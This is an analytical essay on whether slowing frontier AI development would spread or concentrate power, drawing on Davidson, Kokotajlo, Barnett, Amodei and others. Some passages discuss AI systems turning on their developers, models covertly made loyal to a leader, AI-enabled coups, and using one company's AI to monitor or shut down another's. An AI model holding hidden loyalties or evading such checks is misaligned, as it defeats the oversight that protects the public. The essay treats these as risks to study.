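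In an interview with Wiblin (2025), *How AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power*, Davidson also discussed the pace of improvement as a risk factor, alongside automated research and a lack of openness inside AI companies. Davidson and colleagues explain that once AI can do AI research, skills in weapons design, hacking and political strategy might all arrive at about the same time, so there might be no minor incident with one of them to warn people about the rest. Millions of AI systems doing research could also improve weapons so quickly that armies would rush to buy autonomous systems for fear of being left behind.

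Even if no company is far ahead, a slower pace might stop a president whose military robots obey only him, by giving legislators time to write rules about military command and giving armies less reason to rush. The rules would take a long time to write, since Davidson and colleagues recommend testing them against a huge number of strange situations.

Governments can act quickly in an emergency, but they often do it by giving the executive powers that it normally has to share. Davidson and colleagues worry that a head of state could use a war, pandemic or natural disaster to introduce AI throughout the government with hardly any oversight. A country that relies on emergency powers to keep up with AI could therefore end up with the concentration of power it was trying to prevent. This seems to me a better reason to slow AI down than the slowness of legislatures alone.

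### Who wants a slowdown for this reason?

Kokotajlo's group has published the most detailed plan for using a slowdown to spread power. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, the United States and China agree to ban intelligence explosions, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of within a few years. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that it would be "terrible for there to be a monopoly or oligopoly on AI", with a few chief executives or one president controlling armies of geniuses. He wants to let other companies and countries catch up, and he thinks they naturally would if nobody started an intelligence explosion and companies published their research.

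In the scenario, the countries stop in the mid-2030s at systems about as capable as the best human experts. Companies that were behind catch up, so the leader loses its advantage. Several firms in several countries sell much the same product, and regulators make them disclose how they trained it. No company is far enough ahead to manipulate elections. Kokotajlo also wishes that the companies had automated everyone else's jobs before their own, because the public would then have had time to get used to powerful AI before it started improving itself.

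Kokotajlo compares limits on AI with nuclear arms control. Nuclear weapons threaten other countries, and a president could hardly use them to become a dictator at home. Superintelligence would also be useful in domestic politics, so Kokotajlo thinks Americans have a reason to want limits on their own government's AI that they never had with nuclear weapons.

But his plan wouldn't preserve the ability of workers and officials to stop a bad leader by refusing to cooperate. In the scenario, only 8% of Americans have paid jobs by 2036 or 2037, and everyone else lives on a dividend funded by AI, so the country no longer depends on those workers and officials. The plan replaces this protection with competing companies, published research and international monitoring. These might be enough, but the slowdown itself would only give people more time to build them.

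Loss of control is another major reason Kokotajlo wants a slowdown. He thinks AI systems would more likely than not turn on us under current conditions, and he doesn't expect researchers to solve the problem in time. His median forecast is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. His group gives something like Plan A only a 5% to 20% chance of happening, and he puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if it does.

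Other supporters of a halt care even less about who wins the race. The leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants an international ban on superintelligence, called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If they are right, the winner would die too and hold no power over anyone. The open letter of October 2025 combines the two concerns to some extent. It demands scientific agreement that superintelligence is safe, which addresses the risk of losing control of it, and strong public support, which would stop a few companies from deciding for everyone else.

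Sanders is harder to classify. He is known for attacking billionaires, but according to Leicht he has also brought the arguments of AI safety campaigners to the Senate floor and met some of the best-known campaigners. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, expressed sympathy with Sanders's concerns soon after Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez introduced their bill. Some members of the wider coalition distrust technology companies because the companies sided with Democrats in the 2010s, and others because the companies' chief executives sided with Donald Trump in 2025.

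Leicht expects the groups with the most voters, such as people worried about jobs, to decide the details of any law that passes. Congress might then make it harder to release AI without restricting what companies build for themselves. Such a law would disappoint people worried about extinction, but for people worried about concentrated power it could be worse than no law.

Davidson and his co-authors have done more than almost anyone to explain how AI could concentrate power, but they don't recommend a general pause. They want companies to make their models refuse to help with a coup, let outsiders check those models for secret loyalties, and share their most capable systems with several independent groups. They do suggest that governments could require approval before certain dangerous kinds of development, which might slow some projects. In the AXRP interview, Davidson gave an AI-enabled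 coup in the United States about the same odds as a takeover by AI itself, and called his figure "very made up". He considered a takeover by AI the more important danger but thought extra work on coups would do more good, because fewer people were doing it.

The fear of losing control of AI and the fear of concentrated power can support opposite policies. A government could slow the race by merging the leading companies into one project. Without competitors, that project could spend longer on safety. Davidson and colleagues accept that this might reduce the danger of losing control. They still advise against it unless it proves necessary, because the army and the government would depend on a single supplier and nobody outside the project would know enough to check its work.

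For these people, fear of concentrated power usually adds to a case for slowing down that already rests on the risk of losing control of AI. Those who study coups most closely tend to look for narrower remedies than a slowdown. Few people have therefore had to rely on the argument from speed alone, though that doesn't make it wrong.

### Do leads last?

Leads have been short so far. Besides the science test that only three companies had ever topped, Davidson and colleagues looked at two mathematics tests, MATH Level 5 and FrontierMath. By April 2025 only Anthropic and Google DeepMind had topped those, with many other organisations close behind. A company that leads on one test but not on another can't be very far ahead overall. More organisations are also near the front now. Epoch's database lists four organisations behind the models with the highest training costs between 2000 and 2020,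 and more than 20 since.

Companies behind the leader also benefit from falling costs. The cost of developing the most advanced model rises about 2.5-fold a year, but the computing power needed to reach any given level of ability falls about threefold a year, so a company that waits two years needs only about a ninth as much. Davidson and colleagues expect groups with fewer resources to match the leaders' abilities after one or two years. Someone who opposes a slowdown can reasonably conclude that leads close by themselves and that the technology will spread without governments stopping anybody.

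Being only one or two years behind the leader is less reassuring when progress is faster. A group two years behind has a quarter of the leader's capability if capability doubles every twelve months, but one sixty-fourth if it doubles every four months. Followers would then have to catch up faster too. That might happen if better software also made good models cheaper to train, but followers would need to know how the software worked.

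AI companies now often learn about each other's models from people. Filan pointed out in the AXRP interview that employees move between companies and talk to each other, so the broad design of each company's models is hardly a secret. He thought this, along with some industrial espionage, probably stops any one company from getting far ahead. AI systems doing research wouldn't change jobs or talk to friends at other companies, so if they replaced most human researchers, much of this diffusion could stop just as a lead became most valuable. Rivals could still steal a model's trained parameters, but Davidson and colleagues point out that a leader with much better hacking skills could also secretly make its rivals' models loyal to itself.

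Leicht is more optimistic. He thinks a shortage of chips and data centres has kept progress gradual enough for people to deal with risks as they appear. He also thinks companies restrain each other by competing for staff and customers, and he cites child safety and energy use as cases where firms competed to do less harm. Both examples concern products that customers can see and reject, but a customer can't switch to a rival because of a model that a company uses only internally.

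People who favour a slowdown emphasise those internal models because companies hold them back for longer when they consider them more dangerous. Davidson and colleagues give two early examples. Anthropic developed Claude Sonnet 3.5 between January and March 2024 and released it in June. OpenAI demonstrated its o3 model in December 2024 and hadn't released it by the following April. In 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos, a model that could find and exploit security flaws by itself, was too dangerous to release to the public. It gave access to its own staff, a few customers, and partners such as Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, which used it to find weaknesses in important systems.

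When a company delays releasing a model, the public is in much the same position as a competitor that far behind. If a company keeps a model to itself for four months and capability doubles once a year, its newest model is 26% more capable than anything the public can use. If capability doubles every month, it is 16 times as capable. The number of competing companies would not change this if they all waited four months. Faster progress would not weaken the safety reasons for waiting, either. A slowdown would reduce the power that comes with secrecy without forcing anyone to release a dangerous model early, and I think this is the best argument for one that the evidence on leads supports.

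Companies can reduce the gap in other ways. Davidson and colleagues would like them to give the most dangerous hacking skills first to those who defend critical systems, and to give almost everyone access to AI that advises on strategy. Anthropic let its partners use Mythos, but it decided who counted as a defender.

Davidson also told Filan that two separate companies would provide much of the protection that a larger number would. Each could check the other's systems for secret loyalties, and an army could let one company's AI control a robot and give the other's the power to shut it down. This works only if the second company's AI is good enough to detect what the first's is doing. An AI four months behind probably would be if capability doubles every year, but if it doubles every month, the AI would be one sixteenth as capable as the system it was inspecting.

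## Would a slowdown entrench the companies that are already ahead?

Entrenchment means a change in rules or markets that makes the organisations already ahead harder to catch or replace. Many people who fear corporate power oppose a pause because they expect it to have this effect. A slowdown that gave judges and legislators more time would also give more time to the leading companies, which would keep their models, customers and chips and could probably afford to comply with new rules more easily than smaller rivals.

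People who oppose a pause for this reason have to show that a slowdown would entrench the leaders more than carrying on would. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describes an industry that already looks likely to become less competitive, because large companies benefit from scale and control much of the supply chain. Researchers at MIT, Harvard and Berkeley reached a similar conclusion in 2024, according to PYMNTS's *Experts Expect Limited Competition in Generative AI Industry*. They doubted that patents and secrecy would keep new firms out for long, but thought that control of computing power, training data and a few other assets would. Those assets included safety protocols, so an established company might benefit from its experience with safety even if no law required safety measures.

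### How a slowdown could protect the leaders

The most direct worry is that a freeze would keep today's leading companies ahead. David Bellamy, a research scientist at the Institute of Foundation Models, which is backed by the United Arab Emirates, estimates that his institute's model is about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. In NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026), he predicts that whoever has the strongest model when an industry-wide freeze begins will dominate the market. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US competition law, told NPR that companies locked out this way would have to sell themselves to a leader or close.

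Bellamy's institute competes with the leading companies, and he may overestimate how much customers care about having the best model. Bloomberg Opinion's *Anthropics IPO Dreams May Be Eclipsed By the Cloud* (2026) cites a September survey of 200 companies in which cheaper open-weight models accounted for more than a third of business use, up from 23% a year earlier. The survey measured use in tokens, so the leaders' share of revenue is probably larger than their share of use. But many businesses evidently accept a model that is good enough, and a freeze on developing more advanced models wouldn't stop them from switching to one.

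Revenue would also keep growing while training was paused. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about 50% more than in the previous quarter. If it kept up that rate through a six-month pause, its quarterly revenue would reach nearly $38 billion by the end. Bloomberg Opinion doubts that anyone can sustain such growth, but even much slower growth would pay for a lot of chips. Companies could also use their idle training chips to serve more customers.

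Compliance costs could also entrench the leading companies, since a cost that doesn't depend on a company's size takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. If tests, audits and secure data centres cost every developer $50 million a year, Anthropic would pay less than 0.1% of its revenue, but a start-up earning $200 million would pay 25%. In testimony to the US House of Representatives, Chilson (2025) argued that policymakers could best increase competition by removing old regulatory barriers and resisting new ones. This argument is strongest for small firms that build on other companies' models. A firm trying to reach the frontier may have to spend a billion dollars on a single training run, so another $50 million is unlikely to decide whether it succeeds.

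Needing a licence can be a bigger obstacle than an added expense, because a company can't proceed until an official approves. In June 2026 Amodei suggested regulating AI models somewhat like aircraft. According to The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026), all models trained with more than a set amount of computing power would need outside tests for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the others. The government could block the release of a model that failed. Each delay would hurt a newcomer more than a leader, because the leader could sell its older models while it waited.

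A slowdown could also work like a cartel, in which competitors agree to compete less. Suppose two companies share customers worth $30 billion a year, and a new model costs $10 billion to train. If both train one, they split the customers and each keeps $5 billion. If neither does, they split the customers and each keeps $15 billion. But if only one trains a model, it takes all the customers and keeps $20 billion, so neither dares to stop alone. An agreement to stop would triple their profits but leave their customers with a worse product.

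On 28 September the Congressional Research Service, which prepares analyses for the US Congress, reported that some commentators expected a slowdown to benefit the companies already ahead. TRT Haber, the Turkish state broadcaster's news site, lists the expected benefits as lower capital spending, higher profits and support for the companies' valuations. The service didn't estimate the size of the effect, but the savings could be large, since Bloomberg Opinion puts OpenAI and Anthropic's expected spending on data centres, chips and computing power by the end of 2030 at $1.3 trillion.

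Some of these mechanisms conflict, because a company can't both save its money during a pause and spend it on more chips. If the leaders spend less, their shareholders gain, but their rivals have a chance to catch up on equipment. If they keep spending, they extend their lead but don't get the savings a cartel would bring. Chips are a greater concern than profits for people who fear concentrated power, because chips would give the leaders an advantage when training resumed.

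### Whom the pause binds

In the 2023 debate, Pope thought that a pause affecting all the leading companies equally would very likely spread power, because others could catch up, but that a pause affecting only half of them would probably concentrate it, because the other half would pull further ahead. He also guessed that slower progress in chips would spread power, since large organisations gain the most from more computing power. He didn't want people to assume that all regulation concentrates power.

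Suppose a leader is eight months ahead of a follower and a pause lasts six months. If the pause binds only the leader, the follower works for six months while the leader stands still, and the gap falls to two months. If it binds both, the gap stays at eight. If it binds only the follower, the gap grows to 14. The general formula is:

gap after = gap before + length of pause × (leader's speed − follower's speed)

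A company's speed is 1 when it progresses at its normal rate and 0 when it has stopped. The earlier formula for the ratio between two companies then shows how much more capable the leader would be.

| Who has to stop | Gap after six months | Leader's advantage if capability doubles every year | Leader's advantage if it doubles every four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the leader | 2 months | 1.1 times | 1.4 times |
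| Both | 8 months | 1.6 times | 4 times |
| Only the follower | 14 months | 2.2 times | 11 times |

Bellamy and Pope reach opposite conclusions because they imagine different pauses. Bellamy describes an industry-wide freeze that would stop his institute along with OpenAI, while Pope describes a pause on only the leading companies, which would leave the companies behind them free to continue.

Whether a pause would entrench the leading company can depend on what it forbids. A ban on all new training runs would stop every company, but a ban on training anything more capable than today's best model would at first stop only the leader. A company eight months behind could catch up during an eight-month ban. The 2023 open letter proposed a six-month pause of the second kind, covering only systems more powerful than GPT-4, so under its terms a company with a weaker model could have used the time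 to catch up. A CoinDesk opinion piece at the time nevertheless argued that the letter would help OpenAI and its allies extend their lead.

A law could unintentionally pause only the followers, though nobody proposes such a pause. For example, a law might let companies train powerful models only after outside auditors have approved their safeguards. If the leader already has approval, it can carry on while a follower that is eight months behind spends six months hiring security staff and waiting for an auditor. The follower would then be 14 months behind, even though the same rule applied to both companies.

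The table's figures hold only if a paused company makes no progress. But a company barred from large training runs could still use small experiments to look for better methods. If that gave the leader a third of its normal progress, a pause that bound only the leader would reduce the gap to four months instead of two. If both companies had to pause, and the leader made half its normal progress while the follower made a sixth, the gap would grow from eight months to ten. The leader would probably gain more from small experiments, because it has more researchers and better AI systems to help them.

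Companies also keep models that outsiders haven't seen. If the leader's released model is eight months ahead and its internal model is four months better than that, the real gap is 12 months. If only the leader then stops training for six months, the follower will still be six months behind, rather than the two months that the released models would suggest. The leader can also release its internal model during the pause, and its customers might not notice that it has stopped training.

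Chips add to the leader's advantage. Suppose the leader has 300,000 chips and the follower 100,000. During a pause, the leader buys 60% more and the follower 20% more, so the leader goes from three times as many chips to four times as many. If spending on training keeps rising 2.5-fold a year, that relative gain of a third equals nearly four months of growth. The leader wouldn't gain a full four months, because chips are only part of what makes models better. But a pause on training can still widen the gap if companies can keep buying chips.

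A pause that applies only to the leading companies will usually narrow their lead, unless they keep making nearly normal progress without large training runs. The argument that a pause entrenches the leaders is strongest when the rule covers every company, or when followers need longer than the leaders to meet its requirements.

### What happened after Europe's privacy law

There has been no binding pause on AI to study, but economists have measured what happened to competition after other regulation. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, took effect on 25 May 2018. It restricted how companies could use personal data and set large fines for violations. Most websites depend on outside vendors to place advertisements, count visitors or provide other services, and many of these vendors handle visitors' data.

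*Privacy and Market Concentration*, a 2023 paper by Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, compares the vendors that more than 27,000 leading websites used before and after the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect. A week after it did, websites were using 15% fewer vendors for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, and the vendor market became 17% more concentrated. The usual measure of concentration adds up the squares of the firms' market shares, so a market split evenly between two firms scores 50² + 50² = 5,000, and one split 90 to 10 scores 8,200. Most of the 17% increase came from vendors that used personal data, and from larger shares for companies owned by Google and Facebook.

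The overall increase in concentration had disappeared by the end of 2018, although it persisted among advertising vendors, which regulators had scrutinised most. Websites may have dropped vendors in a panic and gone back to them once they saw little enforcement. If so, strictly enforced AI rules might cause a more lasting shift to large firms than the GDPR did overall.

In *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (2022), Christian Peukert, Stefan Bechtold and colleagues tracked more than 110,000 websites from a year before the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect in 2018 until six months after. They found that every web technology vendor lost business, but Google lost relatively less and gained market share in advertising and analytics. Websites cut back on vendors even where the law didn't apply to them. That makes it hard to find an unaffected group for comparison, so the researchers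 can't entirely separate the law's effect from other changes in 2018.

There were also fewer new products. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Rebecca Janßen, Reinhold Kesler and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that the law caused about a third of the available apps to leave, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. The drop in new apps is more worrying for people who hope newcomers will challenge today's AI companies, because the best future competitor may not exist yet.

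The GDPR studies are good evidence that badly targeted AI rules could strengthen large companies, at least for a time, but they provide little evidence on whether a six-month halt in frontier AI development would. The GDPR applied to companies of every size and did not require any of them to stop improving their products. It also gave websites a reason to prefer vendors that looked safe to regulators, and businesses choosing an AI supplier might have the same reason. But a rule covering only the few companies that train the most capable models would impose no direct compliance costs on most firms like those the GDPR hurt.

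### What the companies proposed in 2026

In his September essay, Amodei proposed a plan for companies to limit the pace of progress. Each frontier developer would give outside evaluators nearly the same access as its employees, as banks sometimes do with their supervisors. Companies in democracies would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, and democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed immediately to giving evaluators this access. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination between companies would be "legally challenging" and need government support.

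Amodei wrote that a coordinated strategy would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". He probably meant that a careful company shouldn't lose business to a careless one. But a slowdown that preserves every company's commercial advantage also preserves the leader's. This is the strongest support for the critics in the proposals themselves, because it describes keeping companies in their current order as a benefit, and critics can cite it without guessing at Amodei's motives.

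The November essay moved from agreements between companies to legislation. Amodei proposed five principles:

- Developers would assess the risks of a model before they started training it or using it internally, as well as before they released it, and would report serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed auditors would test models, and the government could block those that posed unacceptable risks.
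- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies.
- Developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve the next one, and an agency could extend the wait.
- The government could block companies from training or deploying a model above a certain level of capability without adequate safeguards.

Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a Japanese report, describes these duties as falling on companies at or near the frontier. Bellamy's institute is six months behind, and whether the duties apply to it could matter more to it than anything else in the law.

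The waiting period would probably set a company back by less than its full length, because the company could keep using its previous model. If research goes a third faster with the new model, a company that waits 90 days works at three quarters of the speed it could have reached and loses about three weeks of progress. A rule that applied only to models that advanced the frontier would slow the leader and help everyone behind it. Anthropic's 14-day wait applies only to such models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A rule that applied to any model much better than the same company's last one would also slow followers, who need large improvements to catch up.

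Two versions of the fifth principle would affect rivals differently. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) explains that a law could limit the computing power companies devote to making AI more capable, or it could stop them from building models above a certain level without adequate safeguards. Amodei prefers the safeguard requirement. A single limit on computing power for all companies would remove some of the advantage of owning the most chips. A safeguard requirement would let a company with many chips use them all once it met the standard, and a company that has spent years on safety is likely to meet it sooner.

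Anthropic's delay in pretraining its next model should help rivals, because only the leader is stopping. If a follower was six months behind and Anthropic made no progress for six weeks, the gap would shrink to four and a half months. If Anthropic's smaller research projects preserved a third of its normal progress, the gap would be five months. UA.News also reports that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and related work, which might slow it a little more.

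*Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical piece from Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic can check when training would have started or when it does. Anthropic had already told investors in October that it had delayed pretraining for more than a month. That makes the delay less of a gesture to the public in November but more believable, since a false statement in a prospectus has legal consequences. The piece also notes that Anthropic released new models ten days before it sold shares to the public, which fits the earlier example of a company that stops training but continues to release what it already has.

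Leading companies are unlikely to pause alone for long, because doing so uses up their lead. Fudan University summarises a 2026 report that recommended a pause only if developers in several countries stopped together and others could verify it. The leaders therefore have the least reason to volunteer for the pause that would spread power most, in which they stop and the followers continue. The coordinated pause they would accept is closer to the one Bellamy fears.

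Altman and Brockman also presented their proposal as a way to avoid concentrated power, writing in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) explains that their limits on superintelligence would rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. Before passing each threshold, developers would have to show adequate safeguards. The criteria for the first threshold would focus on whether people can monitor what a model is doing.

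OpenAI suggests using a measure called perplexity, along with other tests, to set the thresholds. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, about as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing between ten equally likely options. The formula is:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

where p is the probability that the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. Companies calculate it in different ways, as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged, so the same number may not mean the same thing at two companies. OpenAI plans to publish its own results anyway, although they are commercially sensitive.

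A limit on capability would let trailing companies catch up if it applied to everyone until they reached it. If the leader could pass each threshold as soon as its own safeguards were ready, it would have less reason to wait, and companies with less money for safety work could fall further behind. Altman and Brockman haven't settled which approach they support. They do say that shared standards should keep careful companies from being at a disadvantage, according to Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*, and that they want many companies to succeed. UA.News notes that they don't explain what governments would do or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Without a way to enforce them, the standards would depend on agreement between the leading companies, the arrangement most likely to be called a cartel.

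### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture in 2025, before the company had proposed any slowdown, and claimed that its strategy relied on spreading fear. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, objected to Amodei's November essay, arguing that regulation made for companies that can afford large legal teams would let those companies write the rules and shut others out. The search company Perplexity told NPR that people should be sceptical whenever a company asks for regulation that protects its market position.

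Le Pogam's argument is incomplete, because a rule that applies only to frontier companies burdens only the start-ups that want to become one. Amodei's plan would probably leave most small firms unaffected but raise the cost of joining the leaders, which is already so high that few can try. For a newcomer that did try, the wait for approval might matter more than the money.

Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, said "a blanket, privately coordinated slowdown" would lock in the advantage of the companies that already had the most computing power, money and customers. His objection is much weaker against a law that slows only the leaders. Four customers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in federal court, alleging that the companies illegally agreed to slow development and that paid AI subscriptions would improve more slowly as a result. The companies have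 publicly supported a slower pace, but that isn't evidence of a secret agreement, and the court hasn't decided whether there was one.

In October 2026 a draft bill leaked that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. One of the company's top lobbyists then publicly promised to revise it, particularly on whether federal rules would override state laws, according to a Semafor report that UA.News summarises. The leak gave critics an example of a leading company helping to write the law that would govern it. Companies often offer legislators draft bills, though, and whether such a bill would entrench them depends on its provisions.

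Overriding state AI laws could help small companies as well as large ones. Colorado and Utah, for example, require companies to disclose different things about AI. AI Frontiers explains that this is manageable for a company with a large legal team but relatively expensive for a start-up. A single federal rule would remove that cost, but it could also remove the strictest state laws, which may be what a leading company wants. Some proposals in New York avoid the cost to start-ups by covering only the largest models.

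Amodei's November essay is harder to reconcile with the charge. He wants federal rules to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they complied with the law. A company mainly interested in protection from regulators would probably ask for the opposite on both points. Zvi agrees with Amodei's positions but doubts that the proposed audits would restrain anyone. He complains that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy a California law and kept a different one for its real decisions. If large companies can satisfy an auditor with paperwork, smaller ones will still have to pay to produce it, and the public will be little safer.

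According to UA.News, the economist Alex Tabarrok answers the general charge by arguing that real regulatory capture happens slowly and mostly out of sight, whereas AI rules are the subject of a loud public argument, and the public is suspicious of the industry. That is a good reason to doubt that Anthropic could dictate a law to Congress, but it is less reassuring about what happens once a law has passed. Under Amodei's plan, an agency would choose the capability thresholds, license auditors and decide when to extend a waiting period. Few voters would follow those decisions, and the leading companies would have the most experts to send to the meetings.

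Aashis Luitel, who works on AI at the University of the Cumberlands, told TRT Haber that people should judge a safety proposal by whether it reduces the danger, not only by who benefits. Similarly, a company's motives for supporting a law don't determine how the law affects competition. Altman and Amodei could be sincere and still produce a law that protects their companies, and a self-interested company could support a law that helps its rivals. Under the 2026 proposals, companies just below the law's threshold are the most likely to benefit, because they could keep catching up without paying for audits. The most likely to lose are companies just above it, which would have the same duties as Anthropic and far less money to meet them.

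## Would enforcing a pause give governments too much power?

Any rule that held back the leading companies would need someone to enforce it, and some people who fear concentrated power think the enforcers would be more dangerous than the companies. Under Amodei's November plan, a government agency could block the training of a model. A worldwide pause would need inspectors in many countries. In *Half the public wants to pause AI*, Ibrahim (2026) reports a new poll in which half of US adults wanted a pause on advanced AI. But Ibrahim, who writes for the libertarian magazine Reason, warns that government controls could create risks of their own.

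The answer depends a lot on how long the pause lasts and whom it covers. Stopping a few companies for six months would take very different powers from stopping everyone on Earth for fifty years.

### From a temporary ban to a police state

Matthew Barnett (2023) set out this objection in detail in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, written for the September 2023 debate. He wrote only about pauses with no end date, and was unsure whether a brief pause would do more good than harm.

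Barnett called a pause indefinite if the law delayed the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years and the restrictions had no fixed, predictable expiry date. An eleven-year delay could therefore count. By advanced AI he meant systems that can do nearly all human intellectual work for less than $25 per hour of equivalent human thinking. His personal estimate was that such a pause had a 10% to 50% chance of happening. That estimate did not cover the chance of a police state, which he thought would plausibly become necessary only if the pause lasted more than a few decades.

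He saw three ways a government could end up with an indefinite pause. It could write one into law from the start, as many countries did with human cloning. It could keep extending a temporary ban. Or regulators could set requirements so strict that nobody could build AI, even though it stayed legal. He thought something like this had happened to American nuclear power, whose capacity has hardly grown since 1990.

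Barnett expected governments to extend a temporary AI pause by default, because nobody knows how to prove that a new system isn't hiding its intentions. If the law required proof of safety, he doubted that companies could supply it within decades, let alone six months. People who wanted to protect jobs or disliked change would also campaign to keep the pause. Officials might be afraid to lift it, because companies could suddenly use all the computing power that had built up in the meantime.

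*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), which Joe Carlsmith of Anthropic wrote in a personal capacity, lists three things that make AI development safer: progress in safety techniques, the ability to evaluate risk, and "capability restraint", the ability to hold development back when safety requires it. A country that became good at restraint but made little progress on the other two would have no good grounds for ending its pause. Ibrahim doubts that regulators can measure catastrophic risk when even AI companies struggle to, which would make it harder to agree on when to end a pause.

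The economist Robin Hanson also expects that a pause would be long. In *AI Pause Regs Look Risky* (2026), he calls the word "pause" misleading because he sees little reason to think that anyone is close to a dramatic improvement in controlling AI. He adds that people mostly learn to control things by trying to control examples of them, and a ban on powerful AI would remove the examples. One reader replied that nearly half the risk of an unregulated race comes from careless mistakes that companies make when they hurry, and that they could avoid these by applying what safety researchers already know. If the reader is right, a pause with a fixed end date could be useful even if nobody discovered anything during it.

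Barnett then compares countries that refuse to join a pause to tax havens. Most governments would like every country to tax capital at a reasonable rate, but a country with a low rate attracts money from the rest, so tax havens survive attempts to abolish them. He thinks breaking an AI agreement would be much more tempting, because a country that did so might become richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade. In his view, preventing that for long would probably take a world government, and perhaps a war against countries that didn't want to belong to it.

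He also thought the damage might outlast the pause. Before the Cold War, East and West Germany had similar political cultures, but decades after reunification easterners were still much more likely than westerners to vote for socialist politicians. The habits of a global police state might persist in the same way after AI development resumed.

Nora Belrose, another participant in the 2023 debate, opposed a pause partly because she thought it would make sudden jumps in AI capability more likely. She doubted that anyone could establish an effective global pause. She also thought that if someone did, the institutions needed to enforce it would unacceptably raise the risk of a permanent global tyranny. She relied on Barnett and Pope for most of that argument.

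Barnett agreed that a police state would be better than an AI catastrophe if the catastrophe were clearly imminent, but he thought the arguments for catastrophe were too abstract to justify a police state. He also accepted that there was a decent case for preventing AI because it makes totalitarianism easier, but he pointed out that building a totalitarian state to prevent totalitarianism would be self-defeating. Someone who mainly fears concentrated power has much less reason to accept a police state to stop AI than someone who mainly fears losing control of AI.

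### How long could expensive chips delay AI?

Barnett gave a numerical example to show why enforcement would have to keep getting stricter. Suppose that an international ban raised the cost of making computer hardware by 1000%, so that it cost 11 times as much as before. Since 1945 the price of computation has halved roughly every two to three years. After one halving, hardware would cost 5.5 times the original price, then 2.75 times, then about 1.4 times, and partway through the fourth halving it would be back where it started. The general formula is:

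years until the old price returns = years per halving × log₂(price multiple)

An elevenfold increase in hardware prices takes about 3.5 halvings to offset, so the ban would cause a delay of between 7 and 10 years. Doubling the price again, to 22 times the original, would add only one more halving, or two to three years.

The example assumes that chips would keep improving at the historical rate during the ban. A reader of the essay objected that a tenfold price rise would discourage companies from developing better chips, because their profits pay for the research. That seems right if the ban covers all advanced hardware, in which case Barnett's figure of 7 to 10 years may be too short. The objection is less persuasive if the ban covers only AI training, since companies would still sell chips for games, phones and scientific computing.

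Better algorithms would bring costs down too. Barnett cites an estimate by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in computer vision halved about every nine months. Their estimate was very uncertain, and language models may not progress at the same rate. The table applies his formula to that figure and then combines it with chips whose price halves every two and a half years.

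| What keeps improving | Time per halving of cost | Time to cancel an elevenfold price rise |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, at the slow end of the range | 3 years | 10.4 years |
| Chips, at the fast end of the range | 2 years | 6.9 years |
| Algorithms only | 9 months | 2.6 years |
| Chips and algorithms together | 7 months | 2 years |

A ban that looked as if it would last a decade might therefore last only two years. Hanson thinks costs have fallen faster still. He estimates that the cost of getting AI to answer a fixed set of hard questions has fallen about tenfold a year over the past four years, with a range of threefold to thirtyfold. At tenfold a year, an elevenfold price rise would disappear in about a year. But his estimate covers the cost of using an existing model, which affects how many people could run a powerful system but is weaker evidence of how many could build a new one.

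Barnett also tried to estimate how cheap training could eventually become. Using Carlsmith's median estimate of how much computing the human brain does, he suggested that about 10²⁴ operations should be enough to train a human-level AI. A brain performing 10¹⁵ operations a second would take about 32 years to reach that total. In 2023 this much computation cost around $1 million. The brain is evidence that such efficient learning is physically possible, although evolution had already shaped much of its ability before any individual began to learn. This doesn't mean AI developers will soon find a comparable method. If they ever did, many companies, universities and wealthy individuals could afford to use it.

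### What would inspectors have to watch?

"The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, describes how far surveillance might have to go. Bostrom imagines technological progress as drawing balls from an urn, according to Futurism. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey ones do moderate harm, and a black one destroys civilisation. Humanity hasn't drawn a black ball yet, but Bostrom thinks it will if research continues. Ćirković's *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* states the hypothesis more formally, as the claim that technological development under conditions like today's will probably devastate civilisation.

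As an example of what preventing this might take, Bostrom describes a "freedom tag" that everyone has to wear around the neck. Its cameras and microphones send encrypted recordings to computers, which check for suspicious behaviour and pass anything they find to a monitoring station. An officer there can speak to the wearer, ask for a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. Barnett quotes the passage to illustrate what a long AI pause might eventually require.

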